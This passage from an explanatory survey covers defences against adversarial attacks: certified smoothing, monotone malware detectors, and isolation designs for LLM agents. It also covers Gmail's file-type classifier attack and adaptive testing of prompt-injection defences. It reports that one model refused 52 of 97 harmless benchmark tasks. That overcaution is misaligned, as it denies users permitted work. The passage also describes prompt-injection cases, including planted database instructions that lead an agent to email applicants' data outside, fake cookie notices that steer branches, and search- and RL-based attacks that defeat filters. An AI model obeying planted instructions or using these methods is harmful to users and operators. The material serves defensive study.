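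g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise comes from a normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. Along with the label, the system can give a radius R, within which g's answer can't change. The radius is a Euclidean distance: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. If there are two classes and f chooses the winning one for a share p of the noisy copies, then

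R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64.

The defender knows only that f gave the winning answer on 90% of the noisy copies of x, so the guarantee must hold for the worst classifier that fits this fact. When an attacker changes x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps with the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with all the other answers on the side the attacker is moving towards. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the old cloud. If the attacker moves x by 0.5, which is one standard deviation, about 61% of the copies still get the original answer. At 0.64 the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the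 original answer loses its majority. In general, the remaining share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a neural network of any size. In practice, nobody can calculate p exactly for such a network, so the system estimates it from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds with a high probability that the operator chooses.

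More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 49% of pictures correctly with a certificate at that radius, and 67% correctly when there was no attack. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

These distances are small. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 of 255 shades to one value, or about 16 shades to each of 100 values. Nobody would notice if all 150,528 colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels changed by a single shade, but that gives a distance of about 1.5, which the certificate doesn't cover.

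Smoothing fails first when the attacker makes a change larger than R, or one that Euclidean distance measures badly, such as a slight rotation. For malware, it fails almost immediately, and Gimenez and colleagues report that an earlier smoothed malware detector also lost significant accuracy.

### Malware detectors that added content can't fool

Gimenez and colleagues suggest a guarantee based on what malware authors find difficult. Almost anyone can add material to a malicious program with off-the-shelf tools, but removing it often requires the source code, which people who buy their malware may not have.

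Their detector has two parts. The first, φ, turns a program into features that additions can only increase, such as the number of sections or imported functions. The second, f, turns the features into a score that never falls when a feature rises. If an attacker makes program P′ by adding material to a program P that the detector already catches, then

φ(P′) ≥ φ(P), so f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ t

and the detector catches P′ too. A detector like this is called monotone. The amount of added material makes no difference, so the guarantee covers both ten extra bytes and ten million.

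However, whether this defence works depends on the features. Suppose a detector uses the share of suspicious strings in a program, and 10 of 100 strings are suspicious. An attacker who adds 900 harmless strings lowers the share from 10% to 1%, but the number of suspicious strings stays at 10. The defence can therefore safely use counts but not proportions. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, includes proportions like this.

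The detector also loses useful evidence, because it can't treat the presence of something an attacker could add as a sign that a program is harmless. Gimenez and colleagues measured the resulting loss in detection performance with 40 hand-picked features and eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, had an AUC of 0.923 and withstood the attacks on 99% of the samples. The monotone version withstood them on all the samples, but its AUC fell to 0.762. Most of the practical benefit came from the choice of features, and the proof added one percentage point against these attacks. The proof would be mainly useful against additions that nobody has tried yet.

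With the EMBER features, making the trees monotone didn't help. The monotone trees withstood attacks on 73.5% of samples, compared with 75% for the ordinary trees.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every detector robust to a given set of transformations can be rewritten as a monotone detector with suitable features, so monotone scoring need not reduce accuracy if someone can find the right features. Their system ERDALT tries to learn them from examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to count both together, so that the swap has no effect. ERDALT reached an AUC of 0.930 on EMBER and withstood attacks on 96% of samples, but its robustness is not certified, because it can only learn about substitutions that appear in its examples. The certified version fails first against an attacker with the source code, who can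 remove or replace whatever raises the score.

### Isolation by design

A language-model agent can cause harm because the model that reads an email also decides what to do next. Isolation separates these jobs. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describe how it works. Applied to the refund agent, it would go roughly like this:

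1. A planning model reads the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, but never a customer's email. It writes a short program: get the order number from the email, look up the order, pay the refund if the order qualifies, and otherwise send a refusal.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the order number.
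4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before a tool call, it checks the tags against the shop's policies, which might forbid paying any card except the one used for the order.

A command hidden in the email can make the quarantined model return a wrong order number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

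*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, but reading the emails would expose the planner to any text an attacker had planted in them. FIDES can restrict its quarantined model to answering yes or no and pass that answer to the planner. A one-word answer is very unlikely to carry a command, although an attacker may still be able to determine whether it is yes or no.

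Much of FIDES's security came from its policy checks. In tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. A much simpler defence, which removed unnecessary tools at the start of each task, did about as well as FIDES without the checks, letting 20 through.

#### What isolation costs

The planner has to write its program before it sees the data. If a customer's email concerns two orders, or asks for an exchange, a program written for one refund may have no suitable step. An ordinary agent would make another tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks to this problem. They also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

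They also found a security problem when several isolated agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent had to fetch job applicants' details from a database and have another agent send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planner never received it, but it was included in the summary, which the coordinator put into its message to the second agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

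Five models were tested on 97 harmless tasks, such as handling email, banking and travel, and on 949 attacked versions of such tasks.

| Model | Attacks, no isolation | Harmless tasks, no isolation | Harmless tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Harmless tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
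| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Claude Fable 5's task scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised a security benchmark. On the tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, which covers managing industrial equipment. There, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success rate by about five percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by about 21.

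Stronger models generally lose less utility from isolation, but they also seem to need it less. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without isolation, so on this evidence the shop would give up 13 to 21 points of utility and gain no security. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and cite a large public competition in which attackers beat every leading model. Isolation prevents new actions however someone words the email, including in attacks that a model's record doesn't cover because nobody has tried them.

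How much a defence reduces task success also depends on the tasks. In the tests of FIDES, adding isolation and policy checks lowered the success rate from 75% to 59% on office tasks and from 98.8% to 52.5% on banking tasks. Only 5% of the office tasks required the planner to see data before it could choose its steps, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks. Travel tasks fit this pattern less well, because few of them had this requirement but their success rate still fell by 29 points. Costa and colleagues attribute that drop to GPT-4o's trouble with handling hidden values. A shop whose refunds all follow the same few steps should see a relatively small drop.

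#### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the existing steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner must prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks that it can't see. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents with ordinary tools. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices. The system kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

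The refund agent could have the same weakness. Suppose its program pays late refunds if the quarantined model finds that the item arrived broken. A customer could then get a late refund by falsely claiming that it did. The shop also faced this ordinary kind of fraud when people read the emails, but an automated agent may approve false claims more often.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, fixes which websites, tools and values each branch may use. It checks these limits when a request leaves the computer. On the researchers' own benchmark of 101 tasks, branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of attacks on an isolated agent and in none on COBRA. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when an action breaks the same constraints that COBRA enforces. COBRA kept 97% of the isolated agent's utility,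 which was already below that of an unprotected agent. For the shop, a similar rule might allow the "broken item" branch to refund no more than the price of an order placed from the sender's own address.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that false data still misled CaMeL in 23.1% of attacks with its policies on, partly because the software failed to track which values were untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that can write arbitrary programs.

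### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may reassure operators more than they protect them. They mainly criticise the kind of certificate that randomised smoothing produces.

Their first premise, which is true, is that a certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest one with a different label, but not whether its present label is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, and a useless classifier that gave every input the same label with a probability of 0.75 would certify everything. An operator therefore can't use certificates to pick out attacked inputs or correctly labelled ones. Certificates still have some value, because researchers measure certified accuracy on test pictures with known labels.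 If a deployment's pictures resemble those, a figure of 49% at a radius of 0.5 means that no attacker limited to that radius can push accuracy much below 49%.

They also argue that a certificate covers one way of measuring change, while attackers can choose another. The one-shade change to a whole picture and a rotation are both examples. One reply is to certify against the changes attackers make in practice, as the monotone malware detectors do for added content. Cullen and colleagues themselves call for more certificates that don't depend on this kind of distance.

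The third premise is that certificates can help attackers, because a radius shows where not to look for an adversarial example. An operator can keep the radii private, as Cullen and colleagues recommend, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the model and can calculate them.

Finally, they expect the word "guarantee" to make people overestimate their protection and neglect other measures. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can use as advertising. The comparison is weak evidence for a prediction about how people will behave. If the prediction is right, clearer labelling might solve much of the problem.

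The best reply to this argument is that even partial protection is useful. Cullen and colleagues accept this but think that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Their premises support the modest conclusion in their subtitle better than the stronger suggestion that certificates may harm security. A certificate rules out one set of attacks, so its value depends on whether real attackers need to use those attacks. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email containing a bank's logo that has been altered slightly to get past a spam detector. The logo still has to look right to the victim, so a guarantee against small changes would be useful. The same guarantee would do almost nothing for a scanner that checks attached programs, because nobody inspects a program's code before running it and the changes needn't be small.

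The table sets out what each defence assumes, what its operator must have access to, and where it is likely to fail first.

| Kind of defence | Assumption about the attacker or system | Access the defender needs | First point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attackers make the same kinds of change as the training examples | The model's parameters and training data | A change of another kind or size |
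| Filters and detectors | Attacks differ measurably from harmless inputs | The model's inputs or outputs | An attack that looks harmless to the filter |
| Defensive instructions | The model gives the operator's text priority over planted text | The prompt | Planted text that the model obeys anyway |
| Randomised smoothing | The total change stays within the radius R | Many runs of a classifier that copes well with noise | A larger change, or one that the distance measures badly |
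| Monotone malware detectors | Attackers can add content but not remove it | The choice of features and the training | An attacker with the malware's source code |
| Isolation by design | The planner can foresee the steps, and the software keeps untrusted text away from it | The agent's software, tools and policies | False values that steer the agent within its plan |

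## Keeping the model secret, and the case of Gmail's file-type classifier

Besides changing the model or the software around it, an operator can try to hide the model from attackers. The most direct form of evasion is to follow the model's gradients, which requires its parameters, so a mail provider can rule out this attack by keeping its scanner's model private.

The provider can also hide the model's architecture, training seed and preprocessing. The architecture is the number, type and size of the network's layers. The training seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two models that differ only in their seed behave alike but have different parameters. Preprocessing is whatever happens to a file before it reaches the model, such as choosing which bytes to read.

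A transfer attack needs none of this information. The attacker collects files like those the scanner was probably trained on, trains a substitute model on them, alters a file so that it fools the substitute, and sends that file to the real scanner. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Each model also has weaknesses of its own, so changes that fool several substitutes at once are more likely to fool the real scanner.

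In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 public image classifiers as substitutes to craft attacks on other classifiers. Each doubling of the number of substitutes raised the success rate by about the same amount. The same pattern held against six defended models, although the substitutes had no defences. However, the substitutes and the undefended targets were all trained on ImageNet, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer. A scanner trained on private files may be harder to imitate.

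Operators sometimes supply attackers with a substitute model themselves. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) studied companies that keep a large model on a server and release a smaller version for phones. Across 19 such pairs of image classifiers, an attacker who had the small model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. A company could avoid this by training the small model separately, on different data, but it would then have to maintain two training systems, and the small model would probably be less accurate.

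The shop can keep even less about its model secret. If its refund agent runs on a rented language model, a customer can rent the same one and practise attacks on it.

### Secret keys and hidden designs

Kerckhoffs' principle dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation quoted in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park, 2026). Modern ciphers meet this requirement because their only secret is a key, a random value that its owner can replace if it leaks. A system whose security depends on hiding its design may have to be replaced entirely after a leak.

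*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning, even for attackers with only black-box access. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. For example, a fixed secret vector added to a network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract that from the output they receive to recover the vector.

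An operator can easily replace a model's parameters by retraining with a new seed, but the new model will resemble the old one, and many attacks on the old one will still work. A useful secret must be easy to replace, and replacing it must also change how the system behaves.

Several researchers have tried to build such a secret into image classifiers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier with a public algorithm and a secret key, and did not consider attackers who know everything. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a way to build keys into the network itself. An attacker who can watch the inputs and outputs of one system can still construct adversarial examples for it, but those examples don't transfer to a system with a different key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret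 Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how the system transforms each picture before classification, and replacing the key requires retraining the model.

### How 13 bytes misrouted Gmail's attachments

If Gmail's file-type classifier, Magika, misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware. Older tools identify file types by fixed patterns, and *Magika* shows that adding or removing a single space can change the result. Google reported that Magika's greater accuracy let it send 11% more files to specialised scanners. Magika's developers hadn't designed it to withstand attacks and had invited people to look for adversarial examples.

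Google had also published the model. Nasr and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, suspected that Gmail was running the published version, and sent files through Gmail to check whether the two behaved the same way. The parameters were identical, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on this part of Gmail.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: the first 512, 512 from the middle and the last 512. The attack uses the gradient to find which of these bytes most affect Magika's classification, tries other values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. At first, the researchers ignored whether the altered files would still open. On 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

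They then required the altered files to keep their format and function. Most formats contain bytes that can change without affecting what the file does, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. The researchers changed only such bytes in files of seven common formats. They could misroute 90% of the files with 13 changes, and all of them with more.

These figures are for fooling Magika alone, and Gmail has other checks. It blocks any attachment whose name ends in .exe, and it seems to send any file whose name ends in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products had missed, altered it to fool both Magika and the older file-type tools, and removed the extension from its name. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts.

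The recipient still has to open the file. It opened normally in a PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension. The test shows that malware could get through this way, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

### Defences that attackers could copy

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to run a private model in Gmail while a public one remained available. They assumed an attacker who had the public architecture and training code, could collect similar data, and knew how the defence worked but not its secrets. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files to train substitute models.

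The simplest defence was to retrain Magika with a new seed and keep the new model private. An attack that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when prepared on one substitute model, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the real parameters. A second substitute noticeably improved the attack, and with more substitutes it became almost as effective as attacking the private model directly. Changing the architecture as well as the seed made attacks harder to transfer, until the attacker trained substitutes with a variety of architectures.

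Next they changed which parts of the file the private model read, shifting each segment by up to a few hundred bytes. This worked well against an attacker with a single substitute. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own randomly chosen positions, raised the success rate back above 90%. An attacker could also infer the positions more easily by sending the private model files with shifted contents and observing its outputs. The positions therefore fail Carlini and colleagues' second condition.

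Adversarial training protected the model against attacks that changed up to roughly as many bytes as those used in training, but attacks that changed more succeeded almost every time. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up to 15. For a service of Gmail's size, even the smaller loss would affect a great many people.

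The last of the existing defences was similarity unpairing, which Hong and colleagues had proposed for phone models. It fine-tunes the public model to have different gradients from the private one, so that changes worked out on one are less likely to fool the other. The training minimises

L = L_xe + λ·C_s

where L_xe is the ordinary classification loss, C_s measures how similar the two models' gradients are, and λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. In Hong and colleagues' own tests, attacks prepared on the altered public model transferred 50–80% less often. For Magika, the defence helped against an attacker who used only the published model. An attacker who knew about it could use the same training method to produce more substitutes, and the number of bytes needed fell sharply again.

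### The defence that Gmail adopted

The researchers wanted a form of preprocessing with too many possible versions for an attacker to cover. They took it from AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds under a secret key. The private model handles a file like this:

1. It takes the 1,536 bytes and cuts them into 96 blocks of 16.
2. It scrambles each block with one round of AES, using a key that Google keeps secret.
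3. It classifies the scrambled bytes with a network trained on files scrambled with the same key.

AES normally uses at least ten rounds, after which changing one bit of a block gives a completely different result, so no classifier could learn much from the output. In one standard round, a change to one byte affects only four of the block's 16 bytes, and identical blocks always give identical results, so some of the patterns that distinguish file types survive. Nasr and colleagues report that one round doesn't reduce accuracy much, but further rounds reduce it significantly. The extra time is less than a microsecond per file.

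To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded on the private model about 20% of the time. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because changing many bytes at random also fools the model occasionally. Google's engineers then put the defence into Gmail. The researchers released its code, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle as long as the key stays secret.

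Replacing the key requires retraining, which should be manageable for a model of a few megabytes. Whether an attacker could extract the key is less clear. The test with 512 substitutes simulates an attacker who guesses keys. It doesn't measure how much someone could learn by sending Gmail carefully chosen files, as the attacker did to find the hidden positions. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails against anyone who obtains the private model, and that a black-box attacker with a large query budget can get past it. Attacks prepared on unrelated models might also transfer. The paper's main claim is only that having the public version no longer helps an attacker.

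Since the study, Google has also released a new public version of the model that recognises more than 200 file types (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025), so the study's figures may not hold for the model Gmail runs today.

#### What the 50-byte figure measures

The 90% success at 13 bytes comes from seven formats whose files had to keep working. The tests of defences used the full set of 1,130 files, so the five-byte result is a closer baseline for the 20% success at 50 bytes. The defence looks even better by that comparison.

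The number of changed bytes is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Most common file formats have room for over 1,000 free bytes within the first 2,048, so an attacker can easily change 50. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but use the count as a rough guide to a model's vulnerability and to compare defences. The count also leaves out the computing needed to train 512 substitutes and the value of repeated attempts. An attacker with ten malicious files, each with an independent 20% chance of being misrouted, has an 89% chance of getting at least one misrouted.

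Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the system. They regard making it immune to attack as out of reach after a decade of research. Their aim is sensible, because someone delivering malware will use whatever method is easiest, so making Magika much harder to fool than the other checks would add little. But the study measures only how hard Magika is to fool. Without similar figures for the extension rules, the signature check and the specialised scanners, it can't show which part is now the weakest.

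### New randomness for every query

Gmail's key stays the same from one file to the next. A defender could instead make a new random choice for each input, such as which bytes to read, so an attacker would have no fixed secret to discover. Carlini and colleagues consider this legitimate if the method of choosing is public.

The drawback of randomisation is that an attacker can resend the same file in the hope that the classifier will eventually miss it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised classifier catches a file with probability p each time, it catches all N attempts with probability pᴺ, which is about 37% when p = 0.99 and N = 100. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resending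 an unchanged file gains nothing.

Lucas and colleagues also found that three published defences got most of their protection from how they process inputs and very little from the unpredictability of that processing. They tested this by making each defence reuse the same noise for every input. Randomised smoothing, with its usual 100 noisy copies, was as robust as before against a white-box attack, and a second defence was nearly so. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, to try to remove the attacker's changes too. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns restored it.

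The mail provider seems better off with a fixed key that it replaces from time to time. Attackers who practise on their own accounts would benefit a lot from being able to retry freely. They may gradually learn something about a fixed key, but would have to start again whenever the provider replaced it.

### Whether to disclose a defence

An operator also has to decide how much to tell the public. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the smallest possible disclosure, whether a model has a defence at all. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Of their 181 models, 18 served as substitutes and the rest as targets.

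Attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the target. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified 77% of attacked pictures on average when the substitute was also undefended, but only 27% when it was a typical defended model. Defended targets misclassified 15% when the substitute was undefended and 21% when it was defended. Knowing whether the target is defended therefore helps an attacker.

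To find out how much, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of models as a game. These are the target's error rates, in percent, for one attack on ImageNet:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the operator announces that the model is defended, the attacker picks a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. If the operator instead says nothing and randomly runs an undefended model about 22% of the time, the attacker can't be sure of picking a matching substitute, and the highest error rate they can expect is 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points in this case.

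Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and picture collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, which is true in their game, but the effect is tiny. The defender could publish the 22% figure without losing anything, because the calculation already allows for an attacker who knows the odds. Only the individual random choice has to stay secret, which makes it more like a key than a hidden design. Publishing how a defence works might do more harm, but the study didn't test that.

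In the same data, the choice of substitute model has a much larger effect on how well a defence appears to work. Earlier evaluations of transfer attacks had used only undefended substitutes. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 points. The best attack with a defended substitute raised it by 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much. A defender who relied on the older tests would have been assuming that attackers would not think to use a defended substitute, and would have badly overestimated the protection.

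Park and Park argue that secrecy can make a system less secure, because it also discourages people who would report its flaws. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine. Some report the flaws they find, and others exploit them. Closed systems take more effort to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward, and exploiting a flaw usually brings a larger reward than reporting it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system's flaws are more likely than an open system's to be found first by someone who will exploit them.

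The proof assumes that at least some of the honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost, that both kinds of hacker are equally skilled, and that reported flaws get fixed. The last assumption is reasonable for ordinary software bugs, but a classifier has many adversarial examples, and reporting one does little about the rest. In Gmail's case, a report did lead to a broader fix. But the people who found the problem worked for Google and could have examined a private model too, so the case is weak evidence that publishing Magika made Gmail safer.

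## Testing a defence with attacks built against it

Similarity unpairing would have looked like a good defence for Magika if Google's researchers had tested it only against an attacker who didn't know about it.

Many published tests go no further than that. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can query the system and refine the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much worse. They attacked twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (Milad Nasr also led the Gmail study.)

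### The steps of an adaptive test

An adaptive test looks for the best attack on one particular defence. The details vary, but a careful tester goes through roughly these steps:

1. State a claim that a test could refute. "Our filter stops prompt injection" is too vague. "A customer who sends three emails about an order can't get a refund that the order doesn't qualify for, and the filter delays at most 1% of honest emails" is specific enough. Without the second half, a filter that blocked everything would pass.
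2. Tell the tester everything about the defence except secrets that the operator can easily replace, such as a key. For the shop, that includes the agent's instructions and the threshold at which the filter blocks an email.
3. Run simple attacks first and check that the results make sense. An attack on an image classifier should do at least as well with many steps as with one, and should always succeed if it may replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the test itself is probably faulty.
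4. Attack the whole system at once. An email that passes the shop's filter but has no effect on the agent is useless to an attacker, and so is one that would fool the agent but never reaches it.
5. Raise the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off. If the rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably have given a worse result.
6. Read the successful attacks. An automated attacker maximises whatever score the tester gives it, and the score can rise even when the attack does no harm.

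The tester should also run the attacks with the defence switched off. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a standard fixed attack on an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so a filter that did nothing would have looked almost perfect in that test.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand, and one of their tests shows why this was worthwhile. The attacker had to make a model print a certain phrase despite a defence called StruQ. The automated attacker raised its score by repeating text many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score revealed almost nothing about StruQ.

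Defences that control an agent's actions, such as CaMeL, need to be tested against some extra attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's policy, tries to forge the labels that show where data came from, and tries to trick the person who approves risky actions. Testers also record how often the system asks for approval, since people who have to approve everything may stop reading the requests. The protocol defines in advance what each outcome would mean. If the attack success rate stays near zero under a strong attack, this is evidence that these defences are better than filters and prompts. If it doesn't, the low rates that their designers report don't measure security.

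### Lessons from image classifiers

Most of this procedure comes from research on image classifiers, where defences have a poor record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.

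The mistaken claims often arose because the defence, like defensive distillation, left the attack without a useful gradient to follow, and the designers took the attack's failure as a sign of robustness. To avoid this mistake, a tester has to find another way to work out which changes to the input would help the attacker.

Ma and colleagues point out that the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had already gone through adaptive tests, which were evidently too weak. Designers may try less hard or less imaginatively than an outsider to break their own defence, so it helps if someone else repeats the test.

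Also in 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a set of diverse attacks that need no manual tuning, and the RobustBench project introduced a standard benchmark for image classifiers. Tools like these make basic errors less likely and results easier to compare. But a standard set of attacks isn't designed against any particular defence, so it can only be a minimum test.

Testers of language models have had no equally reliable tool. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient-based attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a text of only 20 tokens, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Many researchers therefore reused old collections of attack texts or ran general-purpose attacks on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier.

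### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In the three automated families, a program proposes a text, scores how well it works, and uses the best attempts to propose the next. Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to the text should help. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and trains on its own successes and failures. In search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied collection of the best, for up to 800 queries. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks in a contest with prizes.

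For each defence, they chose the attacks that they expected to work best. The defences fell into four groups.

Spotlighting, sandwich prompting and RPO all add text to the prompt. The first two had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but attacks found by search succeeded against both over 95% of the time. RPO's designers optimised its protective text against known jailbreaks, but 98% of reinforcement learning attacks and 96% of gradient-based attacks succeeded against it.

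Another three defences train the model to resist attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which a search-based attack raised to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence. All three defences trained the model on examples of attacks prepared in advance, which evidently didn't protect it against new ones.

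Four of the defences are filters. On an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, search got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time. PIGuard was the strongest, but search still got past it 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while it reads the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. Reinforcement learning found texts that switched the model to a different task while it still repeated the secret word. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, failed against 76% of attacks even when the attacker didn't know about it, and against 95% once the attacker knew how the second run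 worked.

The model underneath makes a large difference to these figures. This table gives the success rates of a fixed attack and of adaptive search on the same kinds of agent task:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
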